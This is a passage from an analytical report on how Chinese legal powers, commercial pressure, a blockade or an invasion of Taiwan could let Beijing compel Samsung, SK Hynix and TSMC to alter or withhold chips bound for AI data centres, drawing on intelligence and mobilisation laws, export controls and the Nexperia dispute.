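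Some of this memory reaches AI servers abroad. Besides GPUs and HBM, an AI server needs ordinary DRAM for its central processor and drives to hold training data and saved copies of the model. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, sells high-capacity drives to AI data centres and gets its flash memory from Dalian.

Like altered HBM, altered flash would be of little use to a spy, because a separate controller in the drive decides what to read from the flash and often encrypts data before storing it there. Sabotage would be easier, since a server stops if its DRAM fails. But technicians can replace a faulty drive or memory module with another maker's, which they can't do with HBM because it sits in the same package as the GPU. Data centres also keep spare copies of important files.

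The most useful target might be one of the cheapest chips in a server, the small controller that lets administrators manage the machine remotely even when its main processor is off. A fab with processes as old as Nanjing's can make these controllers. There is no public evidence that Nanjing does, but outsiders can't rule it out because TSMC doesn't publish which fab makes which customer's chips.

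### The duty to support intelligence work

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need. The Chinese verb for "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand".

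An officer from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, could cite both articles to a manager at Samsung's plant in Xi'an. The plant belongs to a subsidiary registered in China, so the subsidiary is legally a Chinese company with a foreign owner.

Many Western officials read these articles as a general power to make companies help spies. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on China's security agencies, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that earlier Chinese security laws were mainly defensive and that this law also supports offensive intelligence work. The articles don't limit the kind of help an agency can ask for and make no exception for foreign-owned firms. Article 17 lets intelligence officers use an organisation's premises and install equipment there if necessary. The police can detain anyone who obstructs this work for up to 15 days, and prosecutors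 can bring charges in serious cases.

Other lawyers think outsiders overstate the importance of Article 7. It is a general provision, and many Chinese laws contain a similar sentence about supporting the authorities. These lawyers read "in accordance with the law" to mean that an agency needs another provision to authorise a particular demand. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The law has penalties for obstructing officers but none for simply declining to help.

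Huawei's Chinese lawyers made a similar case to American regulators in 2018, arguing that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to put a backdoor in its equipment. The following year the premier, Li Keqiang, said that China did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and never would.

Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, also thinks the usual reading of the law is exaggerated. But he doubts that the wording matters much, because officials can pressure a company whether or not a statute authorises it. Donald Clarke, another American scholar, made much the same argument in response to Huawei's lawyers.

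The narrow reading fits the text better. Article 7 has none of the detailed procedures in Britain's law on technical capability notices, and it never mentions altering a product. But the broad reading better predicts what a Samsung manager in Xi'an would do. TSMC could challenge a dubious order from Taipei in an administrative court, and Apple is fighting Britain's notice in a tribunal. The Samsung manager would have little hope of an independent hearing in China and might worry about being detained for seeking one.

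### Inspections and reports of security flaws

China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect a fab's electronic devices and facilities and collect its files, with their superiors' approval. The revision also widened the definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security, without specifying which ones qualify.

In December 2023 Chinese officers detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for Samsung before joining CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, reportedly on suspicion of passing CXMT's secrets to South Korea. A foreign engineer at Wuxi or Xi'an who refused to help the security services would know that the services could make a similar accusation against him.

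China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security "technical support and assistance". The term is broad enough to include a company that runs its own factory network, so officials could use the law to demand access to a plant's computers. But the law also forbids companies to put malicious programs in their products and requires them to tell users about security flaws, which makes it an awkward basis for a tampering order.

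Beijing can also learn about weaknesses already in a product. Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security.

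If Samsung discovered a flaw in the software that runs its storage drives, and the rules covered those drives, Chinese intelligence might learn how to exploit the flaw before customers had installed a fix. Nobody at Samsung's Xi'an fab would have to alter a chip, and an investigator who later found the flaw would see an honest mistake.

### The revised mobilisation law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state turn civilian resources to military use. A revised version took effect on 1 October 2026. 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives two routes to mobilisation:

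1. When a threat arises to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests", the standing committee of the legislature decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country. The president then issues the order.
2. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take measures under the law at once. They must report to the standing committee at the same time.

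The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes the wording on direct threats may let Beijing use the law in situations short of war, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. The 2010 law already contained the emergency route, but the term "development interests" is new. 蕃新聞's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026) takes the term to include technology supply chains. An American ban on sending chips to China could conceivably count as a threat to those interests.

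Once the state has mobilised, the law requires companies with military production tasks to deliver on time, and their suppliers, including those of technology, data and software, to serve them first. The army could then have its contractors order flash memory for military computers from Samsung's Xi'an fab, and Samsung's foreign customers would have to wait.

The law also lets the state take what it needs. The draft that legislators published in April 2026 (NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*) covered only requisition, which is temporary. In the final law, the title of the relevant chapter adds expropriation, which transfers ownership permanently. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, said this gave Beijing "a blank check" to take over any business in China, including foreign-invested ones.

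The law's general provisions support part of that claim. They impose duties on "organisations and citizens" and make no exception for foreign-invested firms. In its brief *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), Datenna, a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, lists only personal necessities and the assets of care institutions as exempt from requisition.

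"Blank check" still overstates what the text allows. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 lets the state expropriate foreign investments only in special circumstances and requires fair compensation. South Korea also has investment treaties with China that protect its companies. China might disregard these protections in a war, but it might equally disregard limits in the mobilisation law.

Two provisions come closer to a power over the chips themselves. One covers requisitioned property. In the April draft, officials and the military could have this property modified to meet military requirements, but had to restore its original function before returning it. A company that refused or delayed could be fined and made to comply. If the army requisitioned drives from Samsung's warehouse, it could have them altered for its own use. The provision doesn't fit well with altering drives that Samsung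 would then sell as normal to an American data centre, because the army would never have used or returned them.

The other provision applies in peacetime. The state keeps a catalogue of construction projects and "important products" that must serve national defence. A civilian ferry, for example, might need a deck strong enough for tanks. Military agencies submit requirements, and officials consult those agencies when a company settles the design of a listed product. The manufacturer must follow the resulting standards.

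If the catalogue included memory chips, the military could influence their design without declaring an emergency. But the standards are meant to make a product useful to China's forces, and they would apply when a company designs it, which Samsung and SK Hynix do in Korea. A secret standard that damaged foreign customers' computers would also be hard to reconcile with the law's aim of turning China's economic strength into defence capability.

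Before any mobilisation, companies must also answer official surveys of what they could contribute, and anyone who learns state or business secrets through mobilisation work must keep them confidential. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026) lists this duty of confidentiality among the additions to the law. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues from the draft that Beijing now treats readiness for military use as a permanent requirement for technology companies, though the article is mainly about Chinese AI developers and cybersecurity firms. Datenna's list of sectors that must provide defence services doesn't name chip factories, although a plant with military contracts could fall under "defence research and production".

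### Pressure on the parent companies

None of these laws lets a Chinese official give orders in Taiwan or South Korea. To influence what the parent companies do at home, Beijing would have to threaten to withhold something they want from China, usually sales, materials or approval for a deal.

China has threatened foreign chipmakers' sales before. In May 2018 Chinese competition officials raided the offices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in a price-fixing investigation. That November an official claimed to have "massive evidence", but the government has never announced a fine. In 2023 the internet regulator ruled that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of important infrastructure not to buy them. It didn't describe the supposed flaw, and it could issue a similar ruling against Samsung.

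Beijing can also delay mergers. Intel dropped its plan to buy the Israeli foundry Tower in August 2023 because Chinese approval had not come in time. When China approved SK Hynix's purchase of Intel's flash business in 2021, it made the company promise to expand its output of certain drives for data centres and help a competitor enter that market. SK Hynix accepted these conditions, which shows that a Chinese regulator can influence its business decisions well outside China. However, the conditions were public and concerned prices and supply.

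China's control of minerals puts pressure on fabs in every country. China produces almost all the world's gallium, which some kinds of chip need, and most of its refined rare earths, which go into the magnets in chipmaking machines. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for logic chips of 14 nanometres or below or for memory with 256 or more layers. Beijing modelled the rule on the American foreign direct product rule, but suspended it a month later under a truce with Washington.

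Beijing has gone further against Japan. In February 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese organisations. The ban also forbids foreign companies to pass dual-use goods from China to those organisations, according to 蒋 and 熊 (2026), in *中国出口管制快讯*. Beijing extended the ban to another 20 organisations in June, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese association that advises exporters. Samsung could therefore break Chinese law in Korea by giving dual-use material from China to a Japanese partner covered by the ban.

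A draft rule could also limit the Korean firms' access to Chinese technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, which would require companies to get permission before transferring them abroad. The additions include design technology for three-dimensional flash memory and for AI chips that combine several dies in one package, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

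The flash provision matters because the Chinese firm YMTC holds important patents on bonding, a way of making a memory chip from two wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license some of them. On 7 December, Downing (2026) explained in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that the draft would require Beijing's approval to export the bonding technology and would also cover DRAM. The draft wouldn't restrict finished chips or drives.

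If the ministries adopt the draft, officials could hold up technology that the Korean firms want for their next generations of memory. This gives China some leverage over decisions made in Korea, but only a little so far, because the firms could develop other methods and refusing a licence would also reduce YMTC's income.

### Two commands in November 2026

China has also made it riskier for foreign companies to obey American export rules. Under the revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, the commerce ministry can restrict or ban a foreign company's trade with China if the company breaks off normal transactions with Chinese customers. The law firm Covington sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

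- the company violated normal market principles;
- it discontinued normal transactions with a person or organisation in China;
- it seriously harmed that customer's legitimate interests.

The ministry can also act on grounds such as discrimination against Chinese customers or danger to China's development interests. Shippers, warehouses and customs agents must not help a company evade a ban.

The American rule of November 2026 put TSMC and Samsung in this position. Samsung reportedly stopped some shipments to Kunlun, Baidu's chip unit. Continuing them without the necessary licence would have broken American law, but by stopping, Samsung discontinued transactions with a Chinese customer and may have badly harmed Kunlun.

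Samsung could argue that obeying the law of a country it depends on doesn't violate normal market principles, but this might not convince the Chinese government, which considers many American export controls illegitimate. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets companies harmed this way sue.

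The ministry has used similar powers before. It can bar foreign companies from trading with China by putting them on its Unreliable Entity List. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. That October it listed TechInsights, the firm that had found TSMC's die in Huawei's AI processor. Chinese officials have also begun to object to foreign investigations. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) reported that the justice ministry ruled in August 2026 that the European Union had exceeded its jurisdiction in a subsidy inquiry into the Chinese retailer JD.com.

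There is no public sign that Beijing has punished TSMC or Samsung for the November pauses, possibly because it needs them. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) counts the Samsung and SK Hynix plants as part of China's own memory output and notes that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. If the ministry banned trade with Samsung, Samsung's Xi'an plant might lose the imported materials and parts it needs, and Chinese computer makers would lose a major supplier.

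This dependence may not last. CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E and sent samples to Chinese AI chip designers in October, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). Only 20% to 30% of its output works, against roughly 70% at SK Hynix. As Chinese firms improve, Beijing could put more pressure on the foreign plants at less risk to itself.

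So far the companies have feared Washington more. TSMC and Samsung stopped shipping within days, although the Chinese law had been in force for more than eight months. The choice was easier for TSMC, because it sells relatively little to China. The Korean firms rely more on their Chinese plants, but if they gave in to a Chinese threat, the United States could damage those same plants by withholding tool licences.

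Beijing could issue its own cutoff order, stopping the fabs in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from exporting memory, much as it stopped the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting chips in 2025. Flash and DRAM prices would jump worldwide. This would affect AI companies, but the supply of HBM would continue.

### Access to the plants without the designs

Beijing could back a tampering order at one of these plants with authority and threats more easily than any of the other three governments could. A manager could hardly refuse, whether Beijing relied on a doubtful statute or asked for an illegal favour. It could also send officers into the building and speak to employees whose families live in China. Chinese company law requires firms, including foreign-owned ones, to let Communist Party members organise at work.

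But the people China could pressure don't control the designs, which Samsung and SK Hynix send to China as finished patterns. Staff in Xi'an or Wuxi could spoil wafers or make chips less reliable by changing a manufacturing step. Adding a working circuit would be much harder, because it would require altered masks and engineers who understood the rest of the chip. Staff at TSMC's Nanjing fab would face the same obstacle as those at its other fabs, because TSMC's customers design the chips.

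China has one advantage that Taiwan lacks. CXMT and YMTC employ many engineers who know how to design DRAM and flash and owe no loyalty to the Korean companies. The security services could ask them to plan a change and test the results. The engineers might still need months to understand a rival's chip well enough, but Beijing wouldn't have to rely on the target company to find out whether the change worked.

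The Chinese government could easily enforce secrecy about tampering inside China but would struggle to maintain it abroad. Local newspapers wouldn't investigate, and the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign investigators without official approval. But Samsung and SK Hynix have Korean managers in their Chinese plants and engineers in Korea who study the plants' production data. A manager who discovered the tampering could fly home and report it to South Korea's intelligence service. Customers also test memory before they install it in servers.

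A trojan added to the masks would also end up in Chinese phones and data centres, because the same masks make memory for Chinese and foreign buyers. Chinese officials could try to have separate batches made for export, but more people would then have to know about the tampering. If a foreign customer found the trojan, every buyer might refuse chips from China, including those from the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT.

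The publicly known Chinese interest in these plants concerns theft. In 2023 Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with using stolen blueprints to plan a copy of Samsung's flash factory in Xi'an, about 1.5 kilometres from the original. China is trying to build its own memory industry, so Samsung's methods are more useful to it than a few altered drives would be. If Chinese intelligence wanted to tamper with foreign AI servers, it could approach Chinese-owned suppliers first. Companies such as Innolight make many of the optical parts that connect the servers, and they have no foreign head office to notice or object.

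The processors and HBM most worth tampering with are made in places where Beijing can threaten companies but can't send officers. It could threaten to harm Samsung's plant in Xi'an unless the company altered some HBM made in Korea. If Samsung's managers complied, they would risk prison under Korean law, the company's American tool licences and its business with Nvidia, all to protect a plant that the United States could also cripple. They would have strong reasons to report the threat to the Korean government.

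## A blockade of Taiwan: who would give TSMC its orders

In a blockade, Beijing's navy and coast guard could try to control what reaches TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, but Beijing can't send officers into them. TSMC's engineers would still run the fabs, and Taiwan's government would still have the only police on the island. If the navy and coast guard succeeded, TSMC and the government would need Beijing's permission to bring in fuel and materials, and Beijing could ask for something in return.

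### From inspections to a closed port

In *Asymmetric Spending*, Hanacek and Richards divide economic warfare against Taiwan into four levels: a trade embargo, police actions, a quarantine and a blockade. In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would stop and inspect ships as if it were enforcing Chinese law in Chinese waters. In a blockade, the navy would close Taiwan's ports by force, which is an act of war.

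China practised for a blockade in December 2025, when warships, aircraft and coast guard vessels exercised around Taiwan for two days, focusing on major ports such as Keelung and Kaohsiung. Hanacek and Richards point out that China might not need to sink anything. Ships stop coming once their owners, insurers or crews decide the voyage isn't worth the risk.

### What a fab needs from outside

Gas is the most urgent need. Taiwan imports around 96% of its energy, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026), and keeps only 11 days of gas in reserve, due to rise to 14 days from 2027. It imports the gas as a chilled liquid (LNG), which is hard to store. LNG generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, according to Ifri's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

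Rationing would make the gas last longer. Power stations burn 78% of Taiwan's gas, according to the EIA's *2026 Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). If they halved their use, total consumption would fall by 39% and 11 days of gas would last about 18. But Taiwan would lose almost a quarter of its electricity unless other power stations made up the difference. Coal power stations could make up some of it. Taiwan holds a 40-day reserve of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, but it would run out sooner if coal had to replace gas.

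TSMC uses almost a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council. Without gas, Taiwan's other power stations could in principle produce about five times what TSMC needs, for as long as they had fuel. If the grid stayed stable, officials might therefore be able to keep the fabs running by cutting off homes and other factories.

Helium is less urgent. Fabs use it to cool the most advanced lithography machines, to control the temperature of wafers and to carry other gases. Technical Review Middle East's *Helium supply crisis hits semiconductor industry amid Hormuz blockade* reports that companies like TSMC typically hold several months' supply. Holding much more is hard because helium leaks from its containers at about 1% a day, according to the research firm IDTechEx. At that rate, half of an unused supply leaks away in about ten weeks.

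Fabs also need spare parts, chemicals and specialists from the toolmakers. Many of those specialists live in Taiwan, but most parts for the advanced machines come from the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC doesn't publish how long its supplies would last.

| What the fabs need | Stock in Taiwan | Who could withhold it during a quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 11 days | Beijing at sea, Taipei by rationing |
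| Coal | 40 days | Beijing at sea, Taipei by rationing |
| Helium | Several months at TSMC | Beijing at sea |
| Parts for American tools | Not public | Beijing at sea and in the air, Washington through export licences |

If the power failed suddenly, TSMC would probably lose many of the wafers inside its machines, because a half-finished step often can't be repeated. Samsung's fab in Austin lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal. Samsung said the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won. A planned shutdown does less damage, because engineers can finish some steps and store the wafers safely. If fuel ran down over weeks, TSMC would have some time to plan one.

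### What the Hormuz closure did to Taiwan

The war in Iran tested part of this in 2026. Soon after it began at the end of February, strikes shut down Qatar's gas complex at Ras Laffan, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz to most commercial ships. According to Ifri, Taiwan had bought 34% of its LNG from Qatar the year before, enough to generate about 16% of its electricity.

By mid-March Taiwan had replaced 22 Qatari gas cargoes due in March and April with gas from elsewhere, Taipei Times reported. It also burned more coal, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market*. In May the economic affairs ministry said there had been no shortages of electricity or oil since the war started.

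But it was expensive. The state power company expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). In September, Liu (2026) reported in *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* that the government had put off a decision on electricity prices and was looking for public money to cover part of the bill.

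The loss of Qatar's helium also did less harm than many people had feared. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, the shutdown removed roughly 30% of the world's supply and stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry it. In Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, one industry consultant warned that "a tsunami" was coming. But ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found little effect on chipmakers. TSMC recycles 80% to 90% of the helium it uses and has contracts with several suppliers.

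Taiwan coped with losing its gas from Qatar because ships from Australia and the United States could still reach its ports. A blockade would stop those shipments too, and Taiwan could not buy replacements at any price. So although the Hormuz closure is good evidence that TSMC can survive a long shortage of one material, it is weak evidence of how the company would fare in a blockade. A Taiwanese official quoted in the Taipei Times in April stressed that Taiwan had to be able to import strategic materials even during hostilities with China.

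War games give a rough idea of what might happen in a blockade. For its 2025 report *Lights Out?*, the think tank CSIS ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In most of them the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate, and in the rest the players decided. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Gas ran out after about ten days, coal after seven weeks and oil after 20 weeks. American escorts could get convoys through, but often with heavy losses. The games tested whether Taiwan could hold out, so we can learn little from them about what a desperate government might ask of TSMC.

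### Three governments with something TSMC needs

Taiwan's government would have the strongest formal authority over TSMC during a blockade, because the president could issue an emergency decree. Its control of the electricity supply might matter more. If officials had to choose each day which factories got electricity, TSMC's managers would find it very hard to refuse their requests. The government would most likely use its power over TSMC to get chips for its armed forces or to keep TSMC's exports going, since Taiwan would need the money and foreign governments' goodwill.

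Washington would still control licences for American tools and parts, but these would be of little use if the blockade kept the parts from reaching Hsinchu. American officials could offer escorts, fuel and weapons instead. Taiwan might then agree to requests it would refuse in peacetime, including one to have TSMC alter chips for a Chinese customer. By then, though, Taiwan and the United States would probably have stopped selling advanced chips to China altogether.

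A blockade would let Beijing control what enters and leaves Taiwan, shipment by shipment. It could let in food but not gas, or gas for one month at a time, and it could decide which chips leave. Advanced chips normally travel by air, and if Beijing made cargo planes land in China for inspection, its officers could handle Nvidia's finished processors without any help from TSMC. They couldn't redesign the circuits at that stage, but they could take samples, swap parts or interfere with assembled boards, much as the NSA did with network equipment. Even processors made in Arizona would be exposed as long as they went to Taiwan for packaging.

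### Beijing's offer to buy TSMC

Beijing might try to turn control of the sea into control of the company. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, describe how this could happen in 2027:

1. From May, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan, on and off.
2. Beijing demands that planes land in China first and that ships stop for inspection. But Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's main customers and suppliers that shipments to and from its fabs, and fuel for their power stations, are safe.
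3. Many shippers stay away, and most air cargo services stop. Food and fuel run down, unemployment rises, and the White House doesn't send warships.
4. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion.
5. On 1 August, the heads of SMIC and China's state chip fund privately offer to buy 51% of TSMC. If TSMC and Taipei accept, Beijing will protect all traffic to the island. If they don't, the exercises may go on for months.

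Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely but dangerous enough to plan for. Washington would be in an awkward position because it would have to fire first to stop it. They also doubt that American allies, or even American companies, would agree to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC when they had no other source of advanced chips.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. At the scenario's prices, a 51% stake in TSMC would cost $153 billion. TSMC's value passed $1 trillion in 2025. If it fell from there by the same proportion as in the scenario, the stake would cost about $220 billion, which the Chinese state could raise.

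Finding the shares would be harder. TSMC's chairman can't sell 51% of the company because its shareholders own it, and many of them are American. Collins and Erickson found that US investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei. If those investors and Taiwan's National Development Fund refused to sell, Beijing would need nearly all the other shareholders to sell. TSMC could issue new shares instead, but it would have to more than double the total number to give a buyer 51%, and its existing shareholders would have to approve that.

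Taiwan's government could also block the sale. When the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms in 2015, Taipei reviewed the deals on security grounds and none went ahead. Collins and Erickson propose making this protection permanent with a "golden share", which would let the government veto any takeover of TSMC. They also suggest that American authorities could try to invalidate sales made under military threat. The scheme therefore depends on Taipei giving in, and a government desperate enough to do so would probably be negotiating over much more than TSMC.

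Taiwan's government also could not be sure that China would keep its side of the bargain. Once China owned the shares, it could resume the exercises whenever it wanted something else.

If the sale went through anyway, China could appoint TSMC's directors and replace its managers, but it would still need the engineers. Collins and Erickson warn that "compelling people to do things and do them well is much harder" than stopping them from acting, and that resentful staff might quietly sabotage equipment. A majority owner could stop sales to an American customer with one instruction, but to hide a circuit in that customer's processor it would need help from engineers whose company had just been sold under threat.

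The purchase would also be public, so Nvidia would examine every chip from a Chinese-owned TSMC with great suspicion, if it kept ordering them at all.

### How Nexperia split in two

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, shows what can happen when a company's owner, courts and factories end up on different sides. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, and ships more than 110 billion a year. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia made its wafers mainly in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cuts up the wafers, then packages and tests the chips.

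The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it extended such listings to companies that a listed firm owned by half or more, which threatened Nexperia's access to American goods. On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister applied the Goods Availability Act to Nexperia, the Act's first use since 1952. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government blamed Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, for improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. For up to a year, the order required Nexperia to get permission for strategic decisions such as moving parts of the company or dismissing executives, but it didn't put officials in charge of production.

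Some of Nexperia's board members went to court the next day, according to the law firm CMS. The Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and gave an independent administrator almost all the votes on Wingtech's shares. Wingtech still owned the shares, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains, but it no longer had a majority of the votes.

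China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon ran short of parts. The Chinese unit then stopped obeying head office. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (5 November 2025) accused local managers of taking the company's official seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. Head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October because, it said, the unit refused to pay for them.

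In the same update, head office warned that it could no longer guarantee the "authenticity and quality standards" of products from the Chinese plant since 13 October, because it couldn't see how the plant made them. It didn't accuse anyone of altering a chip. The Chinese unit told customers that its products met Nexperia's standards and passed strict inspections, SemiMedia reported.

The governments backed down within weeks. After a trade deal between Washington and Beijing, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China began to exempt some of Nexperia's exports from the block. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The company stayed divided because the court's measures remained in force and the Chinese managers still ignored head office.

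In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. Meanwhile the Chinese unit replaced its European wafers with Chinese ones. Zhang (2026) reported in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* that the unit reached mass production less than 11 months after losing its supply. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, and in August the court there froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants in early November.

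Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech plans to appeal, says the ruling has no effect in China and has warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders may face liability there.

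Nexperia has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer controls them. It booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

| Part of Nexperia | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The shares | Wingtech owns them |
| The votes on nearly all those shares | An administrator chosen by the Dutch court |
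| The fabs in Hamburg and Manchester | Head office in the Netherlands |
| The plants in Dongguan and Wuxi | Local managers and, according to the court's appointees, Wingtech |

Dutch law could take away Wingtech's votes but couldn't make managers in Dongguan cooperate. When Dutch and Chinese orders conflicted, each site followed the authorities who could enforce their orders there. There is no public evidence that Beijing told the Chinese unit to break away, although its export block and its courts both helped the unit do so.

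### Where TSMC differs

In a blockade, TSMC's head office and its most important fabs would all be in Taiwan, under the same police. The Chinese government would have no local managers there to back against head office. TSMC's plant in Nanjing is the closest match to Dongguan, because Chinese officials could support local staff in defying head office. TSMC has prepared for interference there. It keeps the plant's most sensitive data in Taiwan and sends it over an encrypted line in a form that works only once, according to Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*.

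TSMC's American plants might split off from the parent company if Taipei gave in to Beijing. American officials could ask a court, as the Dutch did, to put the Arizona subsidiary under independent management. Staff in Phoenix would probably obey the American court rather than headquarters in Hsinchu.

A breakaway part of TSMC would find it much harder to survive than Nexperia's Chinese unit did. That unit makes simple parts, and Chinese suppliers could provide wafers for them within a year. No Chinese company could replace the machines, designs and expertise behind a 3-nanometre fab that quickly. A rebel manager at TSMC would also know less about how to alter the chips than one at Nexperia, which designs its own.

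### Would a quarantine help someone tamper with chips?

Open war would probably stop TSMC's production, leaving few altered chips to deliver. A quarantine is more useful to a government that wants to tamper, as long as it lets the fabs keep working. Carmakers had few alternatives to Nexperia's parts, so they still wanted them after Nexperia's head office warned about them. Nvidia would have even fewer alternatives to TSMC, and might accept late deliveries, substitute materials and less thorough checks. Customers and TSMC's own inspectors could then mistake a deliberate change for a side effect of the shortage.

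A tight blockade would stop TSMC's fabs long before they could finish an altered processor. Taiwan has 11 days of gas, but an advanced chip takes months to make, and altered masks take extra time. To get altered chips, Beijing would have to let fuel through for most of a year, as Xi promises to do for the fabs in the Baker scenario, while keeping up enough pressure to make someone at TSMC cooperate.

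Beijing would still lack access to the production line. TSMC's managers could report any Chinese demand to Taiwan's security services, who would be expecting one. Customers would also be on their guard. Nexperia's head office warned its buyers about three weeks after the date from which it couldn't vouch for the chips. Threatening individual engineers, perhaps those with relatives in China, would involve fewer people than a demand to the company. Beijing could also interfere with finished processors at an inspection point without involving anyone at TSMC, and a quarantine would give it that opportunity from the first day.

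## An invasion of Taiwan: who could run the fabs

An invasion, unlike a blockade, would let Beijing put its own officers inside TSMC's fabs. They could threaten engineers in person and open any machine or computer they found. But it is much less certain that the fabs would still make chips for them.

The fabs might not survive an invasion. *How China Can Take a Port in Taiwan* (Sayers and Spencer-Churchill, November 2026) simulates the first 24 hours of an invasion and finds that Taiwan is most vulnerable on the coast between Taichung and Kaohsiung, where it keeps few army units. TSMC has fabs in both cities and in Tainan, between them, so the simulation suggests that ground fighting could come close to several of its largest plants. It doesn't show that an invasion would succeed, because it assumes that China already controls the air.

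### What TSMC and ASML could switch off

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN (2022) that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He argued that an invader would find the fabs inoperable because they need a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. According to NBC Bay Area, Liu said this connection provides materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. During the pandemic, TSMC's engineers wore augmented-reality lenses so that colleagues in the Netherlands and California could work with them on the machines.

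Liu knew the fabs well and spoke on the record, but he had a reason to exaggerate. TSMC is safer if Beijing believes an invasion would gain it nothing. Liu didn't say how long the fabs could run without foreign help. They would probably run briefly on the supplies they had, but not for years.

In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, similarly told legislators that nobody needed to destroy TSMC's fabs, because China couldn't run them without foreign equipment such as ASML's. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

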